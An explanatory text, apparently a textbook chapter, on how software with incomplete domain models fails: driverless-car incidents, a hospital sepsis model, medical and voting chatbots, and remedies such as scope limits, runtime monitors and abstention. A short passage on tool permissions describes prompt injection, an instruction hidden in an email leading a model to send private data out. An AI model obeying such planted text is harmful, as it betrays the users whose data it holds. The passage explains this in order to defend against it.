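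Uber changed the software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking to reduce an impact, and quadrupled the rate at which braking could build up. It moved its own radars to another frequency so that the Volvo's braking could stay on. When tests resumed that December, each car carried two employees and a camera that checked whether the driver was watching the road, and Uber limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Uber also simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the engineers closed this gap, but only weak evidence about any others, because they already knew which case to fix.

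### Driverless cars and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo began stopping or slowing for school buses and then driving on too soon. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known instance on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating an increase in such events.

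Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software already had features to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and that these had caused no known trouble with stopped school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path. The domain model included school buses, and the cars usually stopped or slowed for them, but the model lacked a reliable rule that staying stopped took priority. Waymo discovered this gap only after an apparently separate change brought staying stopped into conflict with clearing the path.

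The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October after a media report about a Waymo car that passed a school bus in Georgia. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought other such incidents had very likely occurred. Waymo updated the software on every affected car between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

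Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but that the Austin school district counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made changes. The update did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved the old software.

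That explanation can't apply to an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The software had referred its uncertainty to a person, as a cautious designer would want, and the person made the mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

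In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the regulator, most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

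The regulator's statement does not mean that the update made the cars worse. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, and the period after it was much longer. More people were also looking for violations by then. Comparing the two periods would require the number of incidents and encounters with stopped buses in each, but even the total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo has had no citations involving school buses since March. This may mean that later changes worked, though some violations may have gone uncited.

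In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman criticises the company for continuing to expose children to a danger it knew about and could avoid. He was responding to a statement in which Waymo cited its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians and said its performance around school buses had improved materially. A low overall injury rate is compatible with a persistent fault in one situation. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools while children were arriving and leaving, which would have prevented many of the encounters with school buses while engineers worked on the fault.

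### Sepsis alerts at Michigan

Waymo could see its cars passing buses, but the weakness of a widely used hospital program was harder to notice because the program mostly failed by not sending alerts when it should have.

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and treatment works best when it starts early. Epic, a maker of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, orders and other entries in the record. Epic developed the model, a form of logistic regression, using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it with little independent evidence of how well it worked.

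*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. At the alert threshold the hospital had chosen, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18 per cent), but only 843 of these involved sepsis. It missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, and about seven of every eight patients it flagged did not have it. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught, and it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

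The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. A different threshold would have traded missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse, but it could not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. Retraining the model on Michigan's data could have changed the AUC.

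Part of the discrepancy probably came from how Epic defined sepsis. It identified cases partly from billing codes and dated their onset partly from when doctors began treatment, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The model also used antibiotic orders as evidence. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion and still give no useful warning. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on about 77,000 patients at the same hospital. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood.

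Michigan also experienced a distribution shift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the hospital turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because the COVID-19 pandemic had caused so many false ones. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but many of the new patients had a fever from the virus.

Ross (2022), in *Epic's overhaul of a flawed algorithm shows why AI oversight is a life-or-death issue*, reported that Epic had revised its sepsis model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The original version did help in a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, where pharmacists received the alerts as well as doctors and patients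 got antibiotics sooner.

None of these studies establishes that the model injured anyone. The patients it missed still had doctors and nurses, who diagnosed many of them. If the model did harm, it probably did so by falsely reassuring staff or taking up their time with unnecessary alerts. The Michigan validation was not designed to measure either.

### A medical chatbot and the person using it

Most people, unlike doctors, don't know which facts in a medical record are important. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study, measured how much this matters when they consult a language model.

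Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a person with symptoms, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine being in these situations, decide what to do and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they normally use at home, such as a search engine.

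When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2 per cent. They were no better at choosing an action than people using their normal sources, and worse at naming a condition.

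The conversations revealed several causes. Some users left out symptoms that the diagnosis depended on, and the model often did not request them. Some models misinterpreted what users told them. In other conversations, the model listed the right condition among several, but the user left it out of the final answer. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

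Missing medical knowledge was only part of the problem. The models could usually name the condition when given a complete description, but that was an unrealistic test. Going from well-organised scenarios to the messages that worried people write is a distribution shift. The researchers also had a language model play the patient, but these simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results did not reliably predict how people would do. The researchers recommended testing such systems with real users before offering them to the public.

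The participants were healthy people imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or less clearly. The models are from 2024 and well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are probably out of date. Better models may ask more of the right questions, but developers cannot tell whether they do from a high score on complete scenarios.

### Wrong answers about voting

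Correct answers about voting become wrong when officials change a deadline or move a polling place. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date. Unless it looks up the current rules, it may give last year's answer as fluently as this year's. The rules also vary by location, so an answer that is right for one voter can be wrong for someone in the next state.

Before the US elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions that included voting logistics. NPR (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that 14 per cent of the October answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The share was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

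The companies' replies suggest that missing knowledge may not have been the only cause. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, although the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

The 14 per cent figure applies only to the questions in the test. Voters may ask easier or harder ones, and may check the answer with an election office. The figures do not measure how many people, if any, missed a deadline or went to the wrong place because of a chatbot. Any such cases would be hard to trace, because a person who stays at home believing registration has closed leaves no record of why.

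### What case reports cannot show

Investigators examined the Tempe crash because somebody died. Reporters and regulators looked into the school bus incidents because videos showed cars breaking the law. Such cases can prove that a kind of failure is possible and show in detail how it happened, but not how often it happens, because nobody reports the trips that went well.

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, with one death, which is too little data to estimate the risk per trip precisely. Even if someone had chosen the route for study in advance, one death would be compatible with a risk anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in 2 million (a standard 95 per cent confidence interval). But the route is of interest only because of the death, and choosing it for that reason biases the estimate of one in 50,000 upwards by an unknown amount.

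The opposite bias also occurs, because some failures are easier to see than others. The Austin bus in the January incident had cameras that recorded passing vehicles. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations around its buses, which might reflect better driving there or fewer ways of catching offenders. At Michigan, a sepsis case that the model missed looked like any other case that staff had to diagnose themselves. Researchers saw the pattern of misses only when they counted all the patients, including those for whom the model had raised no alert.

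The sepsis validation, the medical experiment and the chatbot test do give rates, because researchers decided which cases to count before they knew the results. Those rates apply to one hospital, ten scenarios and a particular set of questions. They are much more useful than a collection of incidents for deciding whether a program is good enough, if the cases resemble those the program will handle in use.

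We also can't tell from an incident alone what would have happened without the program. On the January morning in Austin, the Waymo and five other vehicles passed the stopped school bus. The NTSB describes the other five only as passenger vehicles.

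## Limiting what the program may do

Nobody can remove every gap from a program's domain model, but an organisation can keep the program away from many of the cases that fall into those gaps. A **scope limit** restricts the tasks, people, places or actions for which people may use a program. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the software engineer David Parnas describes an early case. Workers on an assembly line tossed their tools into a box, and assistants found the right tool when somebody needed it. A research laboratory had a contract to replace the assistants with robots, but the best vision programs of the time could not find a particular tool in the heap. Eventually the workers began handing each tool to the robot, which put it in the box and recorded where it was, so the robot no longer had to search a heap even though its vision had not improved.

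A limit of this kind lowers the chance that a case falls into a gap in the understanding behind the program. Other limits restrict what the program can do with its answer, which gives people a chance to catch an error or reduces the damage if they don't.

### What a limit can restrict

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them. Its scope is limited by task, population, inputs, setting and authority. It may detect only diabetic retinopathy that is more than mild, in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. The photographs must come from one model of camera. Health care providers may use the program in their practices, even without an eye specialist. It may only advise the provider to refer the patient or to repeat the test in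 a year.

Limits on inputs, population and task each deal with a different gap in understanding. D'Amour and colleagues found that models for detecting eye disease became less predictable on an unfamiliar type of camera. Limiting inputs to images from familiar types of camera avoids that problem. With the pneumonia model, it would have helped to limit the population by excluding asthmatics, or to limit the task to making predictions for insurers.

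The breadth of a program's task does not determine how much authority it has. An automated insulin pump has a very narrow task but can change a patient's dose without anyone's approval. A chatbot with no access to other systems will discuss almost anything but can act only through the person reading its answer.

Limits also reduce the program's benefits. A program restricted to adults does not help a child with diabetes, even if it would have read the child's photographs correctly.

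### What makes a limit work

Parnas wanted developers to document every program's domain of applicability, and thought a truly trustworthy program would warn its users whenever they applied it outside that domain. He recalled a doctoral thesis about a program that generated parsers, the software that works out the grammatical structure of a text. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, admired it for solving a practical problem. Robert Floyd, an expert on parsing, objected that nobody could tell him which grammars the program could handle, and he could prove that it handled fewer than existing mathematical methods did.

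Documenting a program's limits isn't enough to keep it within them. Under guidance from the University of York, the developers of a self-driving vehicle should explicitly define the conditions it is limited to. They should then show that it drives safely in those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then hands control to a human driver or reaches a safe state. If they can't show that it is safe enough in those conditions, they may have to narrow them further.

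A person or a machine must be able to check the conditions. "Good visibility" is too vague, but a car can test whether its sensors detect objects 150 metres away. Software that analyses retinal photographs can identify the camera that took them, but it may have to rely on the patient's memory to establish whether a doctor has already diagnosed retinopathy. Mycin's field was clearly stated, but the program did not check that a case belonged to it.

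A program that reads patients' photographs can easily stop, because it can return no result and the patient can see a specialist, but a program driving a car on a motorway cannot simply switch itself off.

### The operational design domain

J3016, published by the engineering society SAE International, sets out the usual vocabulary for automated driving. It calls a driving system's scope its **operational design domain**, defined as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" is specifically designed to function (quoted in BSI, *Operational design domain (ODD)*, 2023). These conditions can include weather, location, time of day and whether particular road features are present. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) has published a standard format for describing such domains, ISO 34503, which helps regulators and insurers assess them.

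J3016 divides automation into levels from 0 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, the system assists a driver who must keep watching the road. A level 3 system does all the driving within its domain, but a person must be ready to take over. A level 4 system also has to cope by itself when something fails or it reaches the edge of its domain. Only level 5 has no limits on its domain. Waymo's driverless taxis are at level 4.

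When a level 4 car can't continue its trip, it must reach a **minimal risk condition**, a state that reduces the risk of a crash. Parking on a wide shoulder with the hazard lights flashing clearly qualifies, but stopping in a traffic lane is harder to judge. A proposal published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the best state the car can reach from the state one should expect of it. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, nothing could move the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets the expectation. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car might also have to stop in the lane, but the driving system has then failed, because the car was still mechanically able to reach the shoulder.

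Without this distinction, a developer could call any system level 4 as long as it always came to some sort of stop. The distinction also matters for safety, because stopping affects whoever is driving behind.

### Sorting scenarios under ISO 21448

Car makers have long had a standard, ISO 26262, for hazards caused by faults such as a broken component or a coding error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without such a fault, and ISO (2022) extended it to all levels of driving automation. In one of its examples, an automatic braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The system's weakness is its limited ability to classify objects. ISO calls a circumstance that exposes such a weakness a triggering condition, as moonrise was at Thule.

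Developers following the standard first describe what the system should do and where. They then look for weaknesses and triggering conditions, and sort driving scenarios into four groups by whether they know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. Ansys' *What is SOTIF* describes these groups and the priority developers give to discovering unknown hazards.

| | Known | Unknown |
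|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Test that the system handles it | No harm follows, though testing may reveal it |
| **Hazardous** | Improve the system or restrict its use, then test again | Search for it in varied simulations and long road tests |

Suppose a car in testing drives into a freeway lane that a road crew has closed with cones. This type of closure may have been an unknown hazard until then. Once the engineers understand what happened, the hazard is known, and they can change the software or keep the car off freeways. If they change the software, they have to test it in many variations of the closure before they can count the scenario as safe.

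Unlike correcting the software, restricting the domain also protects against hazards that nobody has discovered. For example, a car that never uses a freeway avoids even the undiscovered hazards that exist only on freeways.

Developers can never show that no unknown hazards remain. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the aim is evidence that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones. If a car's chance of meeting a new hazard is p per mile, its chance of driving n miles without meeting one is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so after n miles without a new hazard, p is probably no higher than that. After a million such miles, the rate could still be as high as three new hazards per million miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in the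 autumn of 2025, could then meet six a week. The calculation also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles in service, so the standard includes monitoring after release.

### Waymo widens its domain

Waymo's official domain in California, described in its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to the state's utilities commission, is already very wide. It covers every type of road, including freeways, at all speed limits and hours and in any rain or fog. It excludes driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved the current version in November 2025, adding areas such as San Diego and Sacramento and a new type of vehicle. The permitted roads, speeds and weather had not changed since March.

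Within that domain, Waymo sets narrower limits, which it can change by time of day, road feature or weather. The widening that passengers saw came mostly from relaxing these narrower limits. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) announced freeway trips for a growing number of public riders around San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. By then, Waymo's cars had driven millions of freeway miles, including trips with employees and guests. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) set out plans for more freeways and preparations in over 20 more cities. Waymo later added freeway service in Miami and Austin.

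In the spring of 2026, Waymo again had to restrict where its cars could drive. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Roads & Bridges) reports that its cars had entered closed freeway construction zones in 13 incidents around Phoenix and San Francisco, driving past signs that said the ramps were closed. Waymo suspended freeway trips in May and recalled about 4,000 vehicles. By late July, freeway trips were resuming, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company made this expansion within a week in October.

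On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a different freeway. Starting 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department cited repeated incursions into active work zones, which had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. Waymo said the Burlingame incident caused no injuries or collisions, and it also suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

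Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that before the DMV lifts the ban, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

Floods exposed a different problem, because the domain Waymo had described in California covered all rain but did not separately mention deep water on the road. Checking only whether a car was within that description would not have made it stop. *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) reports that a Waymo car drove onto a submerged road in San Antonio in April and was swept into a creek, and that another was stranded on a flooded road in Atlanta in May. These failures led to a separate recall of almost 4,000 vehicles. By November, Waymo was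 using its narrower limits as a precaution. It suspended rides in the San Francisco Bay Area before storms forecast for Thanksgiving, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

### A simple monitor for a complex controller

**Runtime assurance** enforces a limit while a program is running. A second, much simpler program watches the first and can overrule it. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller does the work, and a simple backup controller can bring the system to safety. Before each action, a monitor checks whether the backup could still do so afterwards. If not, the monitor blocks the action and the backup takes over. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between the two controllers, so the complex controller can be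 a learned system that nobody fully understands.

For example, suppose a car is travelling at speed v, its brakes take a time t to respond, and they then slow it at a rate a. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a delay of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. Every tenth of a second, a monitor calculates where the complex controller's next command would leave the car, and allows the command only if the clear road ahead would still be longer than the stopping distance. If the car starts with enough room, and every permitted command leaves enough room, it can always stop, whatever the controller's commands. In fog that limits the sensors to 40 metres, the same rule would hold the car to about 40 mph.

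The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the complex controller. A computer continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic climb and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft would soon be unable to avoid the ground, the computer takes over, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

The proof for the car has the limitation Smith described, because it concerns a model in which obstacles stay still and the brakes perform as expected. If ice reduces the braking to 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance at 20 metres per second is 210 metres, and a monitor that still calculates 50 metres will allow a crash. A monitor that shares the main program's sensors may also share its blind spots. The Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber switched off during its tests in Tempe, had its own radar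 and so might have caught what Uber's software misjudged.

Runtime assurance is best suited to limits that engineers can express as measurable quantities, such as distances, speeds or doses. It can miss hazards like the closed freeway lanes. A lane behind a row of cones may have plenty of empty road, so a monitor that checked only the stopping distance would let the car drive in.

### Intended use and intended purpose

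Medical regulators define a product's scope by its **intended use**. In the United States, this is the use the seller objectively intends, which the FDA can infer from labels, advertising and other statements. It helps to determine whether software counts as a medical device and what evidence its maker must supply. Evidence from adults does not by itself entitle a company to market a program for children. The limit applies mainly to the company, and doctors may generally use an authorised device for other purposes if they judge that a patient needs it.

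The European Union's AI Act defines a system's **intended purpose** as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This purpose helps determine whether the Act treats the system as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and organisations that use these systems must follow the instructions. An organisation that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's legal duties, even if the original was a general-purpose system.

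Most of these duties are not yet in force. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Medical software in Europe must already comply with separate medical device rules, which also use the term "intended purpose".

Both legal concepts start from what a company says its product is for, whereas an operational design domain describes the conditions that engineers designed the product to handle. A company might declare a narrow purpose to avoid stricter rules while knowing that customers will use the product more widely. Regulators can counter this by looking at advertising and other evidence. However, a statement of purpose does not stop the software from running when customers use it for something else.

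### Is the boundary any better informed than the program?

The people who limit a program's scope have the same incomplete knowledge as those who wrote it. The designers at Thule could not have excluded moonrise from their system's scope, because they had not realised that it mattered. The standard ISO 21448 treats an incomplete specification as a possible source of hazards and notes that developers may not know it is incomplete. One of its examples is a road sign so uncommon that nobody included it.

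Designers can partly avoid the problem by listing what they have tested and excluding everything else, as Utah has done with a list of medicines that a program may renew. They then don't have to foresee each danger. But the list still relies on a model of the domain, and a surprise can occur within a permitted category. For example, "freeways" is a reasonable entry on a list of tested roads, but the construction closures were on freeways.

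An organisation can often change the limits on where a program operates before it understands what is wrong with the program. Six months after the incidents in May, Waymo's engineers had not solved the construction-zone problem, but the company could take its cars off freeways whenever it chose. A narrow scope also makes testing more informative. Driving a million miles in one district will reveal more of that district's hazards than spreading the same mileage over a whole state.

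Parnas would not have considered such limits sufficient. He thought computers should run programs that people can demonstrate to behave correctly in any situation that might arise, and he considered machine learning untrustworthy because it may fail in unusual situations. No driverless car now on public roads meets that standard. The standard is easier to defend for a program whose designers can list every possible input than for one that drives through a city. Limiting where and when a car may drive can reduce the number of unusual situations it meets but can never eliminate them.

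### When users go beyond the limits

People often use a program outside its stated scope, sometimes because it has worked well within that scope. ISO 21448 counts this as misuse and notes that overconfidence in the system can cause it. For example, a driver misuses an automated system by turning it on outside its operational design domain, whether or not the car could have prevented it.

In May 2016, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot system died near Williston, Florida, when his car hit a truck turning across the highway. Tesla's manual said the steering feature was for limited-access highways, which have no such crossings, but the car let drivers use it elsewhere. After investigating the crash, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers add safeguards that limit these systems to the conditions they were designed for.

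A limit in the software is much harder to ignore than one in a manual. Waymo's passengers cannot send a car outside its service area, because the software rejects the destination. But a strict technical limit also prevents justified exceptions. A doctor may have a good reason to try a program on a patient whom its instructions exclude, especially if there is no better test. An organisation can allow such exceptions and record each one, to learn how often people go beyond the limits and what happens when they do. Frequent exceptions may show that the original scope was too narrow or that users trust the program too much.

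### Programs with no natural boundary

A language model has no obvious domain to document. Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. They describe the abilities of these systems as "jagged", because a system may do well at hard problems and fail at easier ones. In early 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level mathematics questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A rule that restricted a model to easy tasks would therefore exclude some tasks it does well and permit some it does badly.

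Developers can instruct a model to discuss only one subject, but the model may misinterpret the instruction, or a user may persuade the model to ignore it. Limits on what the model can affect are firmer. A language model by itself only produces text, so developers let it act by connecting it to **tools**, such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment system. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and an ordinary program reads the request and carries it out. That program can also refuse requests, so its limits do not depend on the model's understanding or good behaviour. For example, it can enforce a spending limit, allow the model to read a database but not change it, or wait for a person to approve an email.

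In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle that every program should have only the privileges it needs for its job. For example, a clinic that uses a language model to arrange appointments could let it see which times are free and reserve one, but give it no access to medical records or prescriptions. If a patient persuaded the model that they needed a repeat prescription, the model might write a convincing reply, but it could not issue the drug.

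Permissions that seem harmless separately can be dangerous together. The programmer Simon Willison warned in 2025 about systems that can read private data, receive text from strangers and send messages out. A stranger can hide an instruction in an email, and a model that follows it may send the private data back. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks that route. Some permissions are also broader than they look. A model that can run any code on a computer may be able to use every file, password and network connection available to the account that runs the code, so developers often confine the code to an isolated machine.

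These limits also reduce the benefits, because an assistant that must ask permission for every step saves little time. And they don't prevent harm when a person acts on bad advice, such as the chatbots' wrong answers about voting, which could have sent people to the wrong polling place.

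## Programs that decline cases they cannot judge

People set scope limits and permissions in advance, for whole categories of cases. A program can also take cases one at a time, deciding those it can judge and declining the rest. **Abstention** is a program's refusal to decide a case it judges too uncertain. Passing that case to a person is **escalation**, or referral. A program in Utah does this with doubtful requests to renew a prescription. Abstention and escalation work only if the program can recognise the cases it cannot judge. Mycin failed to do so when it prescribed for cholera.

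### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could guess at a smudged letter or leave it for a clerk. In 1970 Chow published a rule for choosing between the two, which compares the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of handing the case over. If p is the chance that the program's answer is wrong, the program should act only when

p × (cost of an error) < cost of a referral

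Dividing both sides by the cost of an error gives a threshold for p. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule as a theorem: the best policy rejects a case exactly when its expected loss is at least the cost of rejecting it.

Suppose an error costs 20 and a referral costs 1, so the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. The program receives 1,000 cases. Its chance of error is 1 per cent on each of 800 cases, 4 per cent on each of 150, and 30 per cent on each of the other 50. If it acts on all of them, the expected cost of errors is 160 for the first group, 120 for the second and 300 for the third. The table compares this with more cautious policies, assuming that people decide every referred case correctly.

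| Policy | Cost of errors | Cost of referrals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every case | 580 | 0 | 580 |
| Refer the 50 riskiest | 280 | 50 | 330 |
| Refer the 200 riskiest | 160 | 200 | 360 |
| Refer every case | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under Chow's rule, the program refers the 50 cases, which is the cheapest policy. Referring the next 150 would cost 150 and prevent six more mistakes, which together would cost only 120. A manager who counted only mistakes would choose the wrong policy, and one who insisted on no mistakes would pay more than if the program never referred anything.

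Adding 20 unforeseen cases, on which the program is wrong but reports a 1 per cent chance of error, raises the total cost by 400 to 730. No threshold can separate them from the 800 easy cases, because the program reports the same chance of error for both. A threshold low enough to refer them would refer everything, at a cost of 1,020. With these costs, referring everything costs less only when there are at least 36 such cases. Abstention therefore removes errors that the program can predict, but leaves most of those caused by circumstances it does not take into account.

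### Calibration and coverage

Developers usually report two figures for a program that abstains. **Coverage** is the share of cases the program decides itself, and the error rate is the share of those decisions it gets wrong. In the example, leaving out the unforeseen cases, a program that decides every case has a coverage of 100 per cent and an error rate of 2.9 per cent. Referring the 50 riskiest cases lowers coverage to 95 per cent and the error rate to about 1.5 per cent. Referring the 200 riskiest lowers coverage to 80 per cent and the error rate to 1 per cent. A developer can easily improve either figure by worsening the other, so a claim of 99 per cent accuracy means little without the coverage.

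Chow's rule assumes that p is known, but a real program has to estimate it. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which developers usually lack, and that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, also warns against applying the rule directly to confidence scores estimated from data. If the program in the example reported a 4 per cent chance of error for the 150 middling cases when the true chance was 10 per cent, it would act on them at a cost of 300, twice the cost of referring them.

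Good calibration would prevent this, because the program's stated chance of error would match how often it is wrong. But if it rains on 30 per cent of days, a weather forecaster who predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and still no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella.

A program that reported a 2.9 per cent chance of error for each of the 1,000 cases would be right on average. But no case would reach the 5 per cent threshold, so the program would refer nothing and cost 580. To be useful, its confidence must also separate risky cases from safe ones.

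A program's probability estimates do not have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers a yes-or-no question where referring a case is a fifth as bad as making an error. The program should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 80 per cent, no if it is below 20 per cent, and otherwise abstain. It should answer yes whether the probability is 88 or 96 per cent, so developers can concentrate on making the estimates accurate near the two thresholds, or train a program to tell which side of each threshold a case falls on.

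### A guarantee and its condition

In **conformal prediction**, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, a program gives a set of answers instead of one. The method guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer, even if the model is badly calibrated.

Suppose a hospital wants a program to give each patient a set of possible diagnoses that includes the true one at least 90 per cent of the time. The hospital sets aside 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose records were not used to train the model. It scores how badly the model did on each one, using a measure such as one minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as a cutoff. For a new patient, the program scores each possible diagnosis as if it were the true one and includes those that score no higher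 than the cutoff.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The chance that it is among the lowest 90, and so in the set, is 90 per cent. In general, with n patients put aside and a permitted miss rate of α, the cutoff is the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The program can act when the set contains exactly one diagnosis and refer the patient otherwise.

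The guarantee applies to all patients taken together. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients get a set with one diagnosis and 20 get a longer set. The method allows ten misses, and all ten may be among the 80 patients whom the program handles alone, an error rate of 12.5 per cent on accepted cases. The program may also be wrong about every patient with a rare disease, if there are few enough of them. Developers can calculate separate cutoffs for particular groups, but only for groups they have thought of and have enough data on.

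The argument about the ranking also assumes that the old and new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order, which statisticians call exchangeability. Distribution shift violates this assumption. When COVID-19 patients filled the University of Michigan's hospital in 2020, fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as reliably as it had before. A cutoff calculated from the previous year's patients would no longer have guaranteed 90 per cent, or any other figure.

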